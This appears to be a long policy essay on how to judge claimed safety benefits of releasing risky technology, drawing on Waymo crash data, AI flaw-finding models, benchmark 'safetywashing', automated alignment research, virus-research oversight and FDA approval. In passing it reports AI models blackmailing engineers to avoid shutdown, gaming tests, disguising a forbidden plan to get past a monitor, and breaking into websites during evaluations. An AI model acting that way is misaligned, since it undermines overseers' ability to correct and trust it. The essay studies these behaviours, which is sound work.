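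Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, have since carried out their own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies running automated cars must report very small bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. To account for this difference, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% qualified, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles.

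| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% (95% interval 60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes with known, non-fatal injuries | 81% (95% interval 68–89%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% |
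| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |

The study by Teoh and colleagues is still a preprint, and their judgements about what people would report are subjective. It is also unknown whether anyone was hurt in seven of the 64 crashes. If someone was hurt in all seven, and the evaluator treats the unknown cases involving human drivers the same way, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 81% to about 75%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

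Waymo's figure of 95% is based on very few crashes. Its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than the human rate predicts, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Chance variation in such a small count means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and leaves a case out of this category if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to about 90%.

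The benefit also varies by type of crash. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars very rarely hit the vehicle in front, but their estimate for being hit from behind ranged from 65% fewer crashes to 3% more. They had only three cyclist crashes and could not tell whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. Waymo's larger dataset has 9 cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65.

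These results apply to one company. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because the competitors publish little or no mileage data, and no federal rule requires them to. A company with a poor record has a reason to keep its mileage private. Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo for its mileage, so their study is not fully independent. They want the government to require companies to report mileage by month and location, which would let outsiders check any company's claim without its cooperation.

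### Which human drivers to compare with

Critics mostly object to the comparison group. The human average includes people who drive drunk, look at their phones or drive old cars. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low". According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards that report totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures.

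Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the status quo, which includes drunk drivers. It has also compared its system with a model of a sober, attentive driver and with people driving the newest cars. But it says it can't calculate a full crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Waymo's comparison is closer to the right one for judging a claimed safety benefit, because it estimates what would have happened on the road without its cars. The critics' comparison is useful for deciding between robotaxis and other safety measures. If a city could get half the benefit by requiring emergency braking in ordinary cars, it should know that before giving robotaxis all the credit. Neither comparison shows that robotaxis are safe enough, a question Waymo leaves to the safety case it prepares before release.

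But a robotaxi may not replace an average driver. A passenger who would otherwise have driven home drunk gains more than the average suggests, and one who would have taken a taxi with a careful driver gains less. Waymo says no public data would allow a comparison with taxis or human ride-hailing.

The choice of roads has a large effect on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and make no such allowance, but they leave out Waymo's minor crashes.

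Both sources find a large reduction in San Francisco, of 90% on Waymo's figures and about 76% on those of Teoh and colleagues. The number of crashes avoided is much less certain. Over Waymo's 82.4 million miles in the Bay Area, its cars avoided about 500 injury crashes if judged by Waymo's rates, but about 80 if judged by those of Teoh and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Waymo's figure includes crashes that would never have been reported to the police. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's total for all five areas would fall from 841 to about 514.

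A decision-maker comparing a benefit with a risk needs the number of crashes avoided as well as the percentage. Even in the field with the best data, the size of a static benefit can be uncertain severalfold when its direction is clear.

Some limits affect every comparison so far. The cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) notes, and none of the figures cover freeways or snow. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle construction sites. The mileage data also don't show what time of day people drive, which matters because crashes are more common late at night. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

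### Miles without passengers

A human-driven car always has a person in it, but a robotaxi often drives empty between trips. Hubbard (2026) reports from state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger. These empty miles make the injury figures look better because the car has no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of crashes involving empty Waymo cars damaged only property, compared with 55% of crashes involving occupied ones.

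The lower number of injuries is real, but miles driven may be the wrong exposure measure, because empty miles don't take anyone where they want to go. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, each mile of passenger travel would take two miles of driving. The injury crash rate per passenger-carrying mile would then be 1.34 per million rather than 0.67, still 64% below the human rate of 3.77. Waymo would compare better with human taxis, which also drive empty, and worse with private cars whose drivers are giving a friend a lift.

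Teoh and colleagues warn that new traffic created by robotaxis could reduce or even reverse their safety benefit to the population as a whole. A Waymo ride replaces more dangerous miles with safer ones if the passenger would otherwise have driven, but if the passenger would have walked to the station, the ride adds a car to the road, and any crash it has is extra.

### What defenders have gained

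Anthropic claims that its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview to defenders has a static benefit. For similar reasons, OpenAI offers defenders wider access to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, through the Daybreak programme.

Project Glasswing's count of more than 10,000 flaws is a surrogate measure for attacks prevented. It is a weaker surrogate than injury crashes are for deaths, because a flaw still has to be patched before finding it makes anyone safer, and according to Schneier almost none had been patched by June.

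The hypothetical flaw-finding model shows how much can disappear along the way. Suppose its developer announces that it has found 1,000 flaws:

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| The model reports a flaw | 1,000 |
| An engineer confirms that the flaw is real | 700 |
| Someone releases a patch within three months | 350 |
| Defenders would not have patched it by then anyway | 200 |
| Users install the patch, on 60% of the affected machines | Equivalent to 120 |
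| Attackers would have used the flaw, in 1 case out of 50 | 2.4 |

The developer's announcement is true, but the benefit is two or three prevented attacks. Published records could support each step up to the patch. The share of flaws that attackers would have used is the hardest figure to estimate and affects the result most. If they would have used one flaw in ten, the model prevents 12 attacks, and if they would have used one in 500, it probably prevents none.

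The harm is harder to measure than in driving. When a Waymo car causes a crash, the crash goes into the same federal records as every other crash it has, so one rate reflects both its mistakes and its successes. There is no similar record of models helping attackers, because attackers don't report which tools they used and the developer sees only the misuse it detects. The 350 flaws in the example that engineers have confirmed but nobody has patched are also a danger if the details leak. A developer that publishes only its count of repairs leaves out the harm that should be subtracted from the benefit.

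A more direct method is to count attacks. Suppose 2% of hospitals suffer a serious attack each year, and the developer claims that access to its model will halve that rate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, testing this claim would require observing about 620 hospitals for a year if the 2% figure is already known. A trial that also had to measure the rate among hospitals without access would need about 1,900 in each group. If the developer is releasing the model in stages anyway, it could choose at random which hospitals get it first, so that the two groups would be similar at the start.

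This is a practical size for a trial, but hospitals are less independent of one another than cars are. Attackers who find the protected hospitals harder to enter may turn to the others, which would make the model look better than it is, while patches may spread to hospitals without access and make it look worse. One flaw in widely used software can let attackers into hundreds of hospitals at once, so a year's results may depend on a single event.

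The method can't show that a model reduces the risk of a rare disaster. If a country has a 2% chance each year of losing its power grid to an attack, an evaluator would need about 150 years without such a loss to be 95% confident that the chance had fallen below 2%. For such disasters, the developer has to rely on indirect evidence such as patches and tests.

### Why a good test score may not mean more safety

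Before release, developers have test scores rather than field data. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) presented as measures of safety measure something different from general ability. They gave dozens of language models an overall capability score, based on common tests of skills such as knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked it.

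Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A developer could therefore train a more capable model in the usual way and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety. The researchers call this "safetywashing". The models they tested are now old, so the exact correlations may have changed, but any new benchmark could have the same problem.

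A score that correlates with capability can still be useful. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes, for example, may be safer for someone asking about medicine doses. The correlation is a problem when the same capability also increases the danger, as skill at finding flaws does.

A reviewer can partly correct for this by comparing the model's score with the usual score for models of the same general ability. If such models usually score 80 on a safety benchmark and the new one scores 82, the reviewer can credit the developer's safety work with only about 2 of the 82 points. This again tests additionality, with ordinary models as the counterfactual.

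### Properties that behaviour can't reveal

Behavioural tests look only at what a model does, so they cannot verify some claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that these tests are often good enough to show that a model has an ability, or to measure bias, but object to using them to show that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one.

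Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because a pass doesn't change the odds if models with and without a hidden objective are both certain to pass. The argument is weaker if hiding is difficult. If a reviewer starts with even odds and the test would expose a hidden objective 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 50% to about 41%, which is some evidence but far from proof.

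Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents. They compared the model access that each document's safety claims would require with the access that outside testers usually get. In each of their seven main examples, which include Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the two differed for at least one claim. They see the largest gap in claims about hidden objectives and deception.

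Seth and Sankarapu's reading of what the laws demand is open to question. A developer can comply with SB 53, for example, without proving that its model has no hidden objective. They acknowledge that a company can meet the letter of a law with its own documents, and that they checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording. They argue more convincingly that people may take these documents as proof of more than anyone has verified.

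They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if deception were as rare as one answer in 1,000, about 91% of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

Critics reply that these methods are too immature to rely on, and that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. To address the second objection, Seth and Sankarapu want three kinds of internal evidence to agree before anyone trusts the result. They think outside testers could already use probes on moderately sized models in a secure environment, but that the full set of checks is not yet practical for the largest models. If trials of the approach fail, they think governments should ask developers to prove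 less rather than accept weak evidence for a strong claim.

The same difficulty could affect the flaw-finding model if its developer also lets it write the repairs. The claimed benefit would then depend on the model not planting weaknesses in them, and good repairs during testing would not show this if the model could tell a test from real use. Independent engineers could instead check repairs that customers had already installed. By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, finding no sabotage in 3,000 randomly chosen repairs would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 was sabotaged. This would work only if the engineers could recognise a planted weakness and the model could not predict which repairs they would check.

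## Judging benefits that arrive later

An engineer can check a software repair as soon as a customer installs it. But if the developer of the flaw-finding model says that selling it will lead to research that prevents a disaster in five years, no one can check that yet. The decision-maker has to work out how the sale would help prevent the disaster and how likely each step is.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report depends on several chains of this kind, including the spread of Anthropic's safety practices to other developers and the company's influence on governments. Developers can also claim that they learn from watching people use their models, or that the models will do safety research.

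### Learning from use

A developer that releases a model may discover failures that its tests missed and correct them before it builds something more dangerous. This works only if the failure shows up in use, someone notices it, and the correction carries over to later models.

Some kinds of misuse are hard to discover without observing how people use deployed models. Anthropic concluded from the cases it disrupted up to August 2026 that AI's ability to write attack code matters less than the speed and reach AI gives attackers at every stage of a break-in. Laboratory tests of code-writing would not have shown this.

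Release seems to teach developers less about how models behave. In February Anthropic wrote that the less serious problems it had seen in use, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 writing code that passed a test without solving the problem, had generally appeared in testing too. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its tests are reasonably comprehensive. If it is right, public release adds little to what developers learn from testing. A developer can't easily claim both that its tests find nearly everything and that it has to release a model to find its problems.

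A developer can have records of a failure and not learn from them, even when the failure happened inside the company, where it should have been easiest to spot. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real websites during evaluations only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its logs. Anthropic also disclosed in August that it had once again trained models on transcripts from an experiment about deceptive behaviour. It had misconfigured the filters that should have removed them, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

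The safety lessons from a wide release should be compared with what the developer would have learned from a smaller one, or from incidents at other companies. Common kinds of misuse might appear within weeks, but a rare failure could take years. To support a claim that the wide release taught it more, the developer could list the questions it expects the release to answer, then record when each new problem first occurred, when staff noticed it and when they fixed it. An outsider could then count how many problems only public use revealed, and how many came back in the next model.

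### Safety research on frontier models

Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models, so researchers need those models to study it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models from across the industry were put into fictional dilemmas, some took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found the problem while training Claude 4, then its most advanced family of models, and would not have found it in a model too weak to plan blackmail.

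But Anthropic could study Claude 4 during training without selling it to anyone. Being able to study a frontier model is a reason to build one, but a developer needs a further reason to release it. Anthropic has since shown that a developer can build a model without releasing it. Axios reported in August that the company did not plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model.

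Releasing a model does allow outsiders to help find misbehaviour. Anthropic estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are looking for serious misbehaviour in its deployed models at any time. Much of that work might continue if the company gave access only to researchers, although millions of ordinary people sometimes reveal unusual failures by using a model in ways nobody planned.

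Research can also arrive too late. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post explaining its change of policy, describes a laboratory trial the company supported to find out whether AI helps people with practical biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A reviewer can test whether a study needed a frontier model by repeating it on an older model and checking whether the result is the same. The reviewer should also ask whether another company's model would have worked as well, since models from several companies showed the blackmail problem.

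### Practices that other developers copy

A safety practice that spreads through the industry could prevent far more harm than one company can alone. But the company that introduced it deserves credit only if rivals would otherwise have adopted it later or not at all, and only for as long as they keep using it.

The best evidence for Anthropic's claim is the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies later installed bioweapons filters like Anthropic's. GovAI, an outside source, confirms that the idea spread. It counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks and says these documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

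It is less clear how much of this Anthropic caused. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At another summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. OpenAI's first framework appeared in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's appeared a few days before the Seoul summit. Governments might have obtained similar documents without Anthropic, although the companies would then have had no detailed example to follow. Early drafts of the rival frameworks, or interviews with the people who wrote them, could show how much those companies borrowed from Anthropic's.

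Anthropic dropped the most demanding commitment, its promise to pause, in February 2026. It also turned a future commitment to protect its models from theft by foreign governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. OpenAI's framework has an exception for when rivals are careless. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place, so the practices that survived were the ones the company had found it could sustain. Someone checking this claim should therefore compare the terms of each framework from year to year, because counting the companies that have a framework would not have revealed the loss of the promise to pause.

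Anthropic's claim that other developers widely use its research methods is harder to check. Anthropic notes that more than 1,000 papers cited its work on Constitutional AI in 2025. Citations show that researchers know about a method, but another developer's technical reports would be better evidence that the developer uses it to train models.

### Informing governments

A frontier developer is often the first to learn what a new model can do. If the developer tells officials, they may pass rules that reduce the danger from every developer's systems. Anthropic argues that building some of the most capable models gives it credibility it would otherwise lack.

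Anthropic's assessment of this route is mixed. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous level of capability would persuade governments and other companies to act together. In February it wrote that this mostly had not happened, because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached that level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that there had been little progress on safety in federal policy. It reported more progress in California, New York and Europe.

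Developers also have reasons to tell governments less than they know. GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could have forced it to adopt expensive safeguards or pause. When Congress asked about the break-ins during evaluations, Anthropic did not fully answer, according to Rep. Casar's office, whether it could now confirm that the three known incidents were the only ones or whether anyone had warned it beforehand. This is one congressman's complaint, and Anthropic did reveal the incidents, but it shows why a developer's credibility has to rest on more than its position in the market.

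Governments can also test models themselves. thezvi thinks the UK's AI Security Institute has been much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new ways around the company's filters, though the institute still needed access to the models. To judge what the developer contributed, a reviewer could compare what officials knew before and after a disclosure, then look for decisions that cite it. Legislation can take years, so even a clear effect on a bill may come after the model that prompted it is obsolete.

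### Keeping less careful developers from leading

Anthropic argues against pausing alone because less careful companies could then take the lead. The corresponding claimed benefit of release is that each sale gives customers and revenue to a careful developer instead of a careless one. The careless developer would then have less money and talent, and the careful one would be ahead when the most dangerous systems arrive.

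The benefit of a careful company staying at the frontier depends on how much safer it is than the company that would otherwise lead. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 6% if a careless company leads and 4% if a careful one does. By staying at the frontier, the careful company raises its chance of leading from 30% to 50%, which reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fifth of the two-point difference, or 0.4 percentage points. If its presence also speeds up the race and so adds half a point to the risk whoever leads, the overall risk rises by 0.1 percentage points.

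A reviewer could ask independent testers to compare the companies' safeguards, and could check where a developer's new customers came from. If most had never paid for AI before, the release expanded the market more than it weakened a rival. The reviewer could also check whether the rival sped up its own releases in response. The benefit may not arrive for years, and it disappears if the careful company loses its lead in the meantime or becomes careless under pressure to keep it. Anthropic acknowledges that it should not preserve its position at the frontier "at all costs", but it does not say under what circumstances it would give that position up.

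### AI systems that do safety research

If AI models can do safety research, they might find protections as quickly as other AI models create dangers. Researchers can measure some of this claim now.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to train other models to misbehave less. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, with a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure that benchmarks already measured, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The models being trained were small and available for anyone to download.

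For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 on a scale ending at 1 has closed 75% of the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if there is no improvement on even one of them. They also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

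The researchers took steps to prevent misleading gains. Claude never saw the test questions, and a separate monitor read its code before each run. For each failure, they also kept one benchmark secret from Claude. The leading method improved the score on that benchmark in all ten cases, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all the tests with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Anthropic reports that 26% to 96% of the gap was closed, depending on the failure.

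For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans had to submit a method without seeing its score, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The size of Claude's advantage also depends on which human result it is compared with. For deception, Anthropic contrasts the 85% of the gap that Claude closed with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but it also says that Claude did only 20% better than the best human.

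Cost is a clearer advantage. Claude cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers $150. Not counting the chips for training, five copies running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one human working eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also found that Claude tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In other cases, Claude imitated the benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that a model trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

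#### From small models to real ones

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its usual safety training. In about 60 hours, Claude brought the model's score to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, but Claude was improving the model's Petri score directly this time, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The experiment covered only the same ten failures, whereas Anthropic's ordinary training has to deal with many others. Nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

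An earlier study gives a reason not to rely on results from small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a much weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could achieve, and Claude closed 97%. When Anthropic tried the most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The trial tested only one method with a simple form of scoring, so a better one might have found an improvement. Still, a decision-maker who had treated the 97% as a safety benefit would have been counting on an improvement that the trial didn't find.

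Both studies used problems that a computer could score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research is more dangerous on problems that are hard for people to judge, because human reviewers may miss the AI's mistakes. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such problems. Some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark, and those might be the most serious.

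The studies therefore give evidence that AI can find useful methods for well-understood failures. They don't show how many of those methods human researchers would soon have found without it, or whether the methods make real accidents less likely. A stronger trial would apply Claude's best methods to one of two otherwise identical production models and have outsiders compare the models' behaviour over several months. The company could run it without a public release.

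The same ability can also speed up research that makes AI more powerful. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. If the hardest safety failures appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, Claude can't test hundreds of ideas at 30 minutes each.

### The harm from speeding up other developers

According to its February report, Anthropic may speed up developers with weaker safeguards in several ways besides attracting investment to AI. Rivals can train models on Claude's outputs, learn from leaks, or work out how Anthropic made its improvements. Anthropic's orders for computing power can also lead suppliers to build more of it. thezvi adds that other developers use Claude in their work on AI, against Anthropic's terms.

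Anthropic gives arguments on both sides about whether faster development is dangerous:

| Why faster development may increase risk | Why it may reduce risk |
|---|---|
| Researchers have less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous | Democracies may keep their lead over authoritarian states |
| Developers have less time to improve their safeguards | Developers may build advanced AI with today's methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some others to produce dangerous goals |
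| Society has less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it | Advanced AI may arrive while computing power is scarcer, which could limit how fast it improves afterwards |

The arguments in the right-hand column depend heavily on who speeds up. If developers in authoritarian states copy Claude's abilities, Anthropic's progress helps close the gap that Anthropic hopes to preserve. The argument about scarce computing power also conflicts with Anthropic's observation that its purchases increase the supply. The arguments in the left-hand column apply whichever developer is ahead, although the lost time matters less if people would not have used it well.

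The report may also understate how soon this could become a problem. METR criticised the report's section on automated research for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it can automate all of that research. By August, Anthropic was reporting signs of such acceleration, according to Axios.

Nobody can measure the total effect directly, but some of its parts leave evidence. Investigators could record how long rivals take to match each new capability, and whether they do so faster after a public release. They could also compare rivals' announced spending and release dates before and after a release. If rivals catch up just as quickly with models that Anthropic keeps private, release is not the main cause.

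### Discounting a chain of uncertain steps

A decision-maker can turn a dynamic claim into a rough number by multiplying:

value = size × chance of success × chance it would not have happened anyway × chance it arrives in time − harm from acceleration.

The size is the harm the benefit would prevent if everything went as the developer hopes. Suppose that the flaw-finding developer's safety research could prevent losses of 100. It has a 50% chance of succeeding, a 30% chance of being something nobody else would have done, and a 60% chance of arriving in time. Its value before subtracting acceleration is

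100 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 9.

In the earlier example, the model's expected harm was 10, so even if acceleration did no harm, this research could not justify the release without the static benefit to defenders.

Small errors in the factors have a large effect on the answer. Changing each of the three probabilities by 20 percentage points gives these results:

| Estimate | Success | Not anyway | In time | Value before acceleration |
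|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 28 |
| Central | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Pessimistic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The optimistic value is 23 times the pessimistic one, though no single probability looks unreasonable. If each of the four factors, including size, is typically wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four when the errors are unrelated, because some of them cancel. If one hopeful person overestimates all four by a factor of two, the product is 16 times too high, so different people should estimate the factors separately.

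The factors themselves are also related. Research that is likely to succeed is often research that others would do anyway. Suppose there is an even chance that the flaw-finding developer's research problem is easy. An easy problem gives a 90% chance of success but only a 10% chance that nobody else would solve it. A hard problem gives a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance that nobody else would. The averages are 50% and 30%, as before, but the chance that the developer succeeds and nobody else would have is

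0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.07,

not 0.15. The value falls from 9 to 4.2. To avoid this mistake, the decision-maker should estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have gone as hoped. Given that the developer succeeds, the chance that nobody else would have done so is only 14%.

Often someone else would have made the same discovery later. The estimate of the benefit should then count only the time gained, as with the rival's flaw-finding model.

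Acceleration leaves less time for the developer's research to produce results. Its chance of arriving in time might fall from 60% to 40%, which would reduce its value from 9 to 6. Acceleration also leaves less time for everyone else's safety work. If that work would have prevented losses of 200, and the release brings danger forward enough to make 5% of it too late, the loss is 10, which alone is more than the 9 the developer's research was originally worth.

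The exact product means little when there is so much uncertainty. The formula is more useful for finding which assumption a claim depends on, and for spotting developers that have estimated only the size of a benefit.

### Releasing automated cars early

Researchers have modelled a similar question for automated cars. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety regulator, asked how many people would die while the country waited for perfect automated cars. The year before, 35,200 people had died on American roads, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer his question in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report.

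In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars would arrive, how fast people would adopt them and how quickly they would improve. An important assumption was that the cars improve faster once they are on the road.

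Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release could save thousands of lives over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the short-term scenarios and in every long-term one.

These figures come from a model, so they show what follows from its assumptions. A simpler calculation shows how much work the learning assumption can do. Imagine that automated cars would replace drivers who now cause 7,000 deaths a year. The cars start out 10% safer and without road experience would become 75% safer after ten years, but with it they would need only five. Assume steady improvement up to 75% and none afterwards:

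| Policy | Lives saved over 15 years |
|---|---|
| Wait ten years, until the cars are 75% safer | 26,250 |
| Release now, with no extra learning from road use | 53,725 |
| Release now, with faster learning | 65,100 |

Releasing self-driving cars early saves 38,850 more lives than waiting, but only 11,375 of those depend on the cars learning faster. The rest come from replacing human drivers with cars that are already safer. If the cars had started out more dangerous than human drivers, the case for early release would have depended entirely on the forecast that they would improve.

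A developer can use this precedent to argue against waiting for a perfect AI model, provided it can show that its current model reduces harm from the start. The precedent gives much less support to releasing a model that is dangerous now in the hope of learning to make it safe. Car crashes also happen one at a time, so a regulator can stop the programme after a bad month, but it may not have that chance after an AI catastrophe.

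Waymo's history suggests that a gradual release can provide much of the learning without exposing everyone to the early mistakes. Its cars gained experience on a small share of American roads, and researchers found large reductions in injuries while the fleet was still small.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

A debate over virus research shows what can happen when nobody checks a dynamic claim afterwards. In 2011 the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said that knowing which mutations allowed this would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in nature and prepare vaccines sooner. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

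In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It then commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's final report, published in 2016, quantified the risk of laboratory accidents but assessed the benefits qualitatively, comparing them with what safer kinds of research could achieve.

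The assessment found some fairly direct benefits. For example, strains that grow better in the laboratory help manufacturers produce flu vaccines, and they can measure the extra yield. The claim about spotting pandemics early was much less certain, because health agencies would have to find the right virus in time, predict correctly how its mutations would affect people, and act on the warning.

The health department ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them. Reviewers had to judge that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question as well. The second requirement resembles the additionality test in merger law. However, the department reviewed only a few projects in the following years, and it did so in private, so outsiders could not see how it weighed the benefits.

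A broader policy, issued in May 2024, gave research institutions more responsibility for identifying dangerous work and assessing its risks and benefits. The day before it was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

Neither the 2017 procedure nor the 2024 policy made approval depend on a later check of whether the promised benefits had arrived. Supporters can point out that laboratories look for the published mutations in samples from birds and people. This shows that scientists use the knowledge, but not that it has stopped or shortened an outbreak. To test whether it has, investigators would have to find cases where detecting the mutations led to an earlier response, and work out whether safer research would have given the same warning. The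 American government paused, restarted and suspended the research over 11 years without establishing whether its main claimed benefit was real.

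## Proof before approval, or approval on conditions

A regulator can demand full proof before release, approve a product on early evidence and demand the rest by a deadline, or allow the release and rely on reports and lawsuits afterwards. Drug regulators do set such deadlines, and their record shows what happens when the evidence comes late or not at all. The American government never set a deadline for virus researchers to show that their work had helped anyone.

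| | Full proof before release | Conditional approval | Release, then reporting and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer submits | Evidence that the benefit occurs in practice | Early evidence, with a plan and a deadline for the rest | Reports of incidents after release |
| Who checks | The regulator, before release | The regulator, before release and again at the deadline | A regulator or court, after something goes wrong |
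| What happens if the benefit doesn't appear | The developer can't release the product | The approval ends | Usually nothing |
| Where the design fails | Some benefits appear only in wide use, and people go without the product in the meantime | The developer earns money while the proof is late | Nobody has to look for a missing benefit |

### Full proof before release

Between 1938 and 1962, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Congress added the second requirement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. A company now tests a drug on volunteers, usually in three phases of increasing size, and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the agency's reviewers don't find substantial evidence of a benefit, the company can't sell the drug.

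After the 1962 law, the FDA also had experts review the drugs that companies had introduced since 1938 without having to prove that they worked. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years without noticing that they were ineffective.

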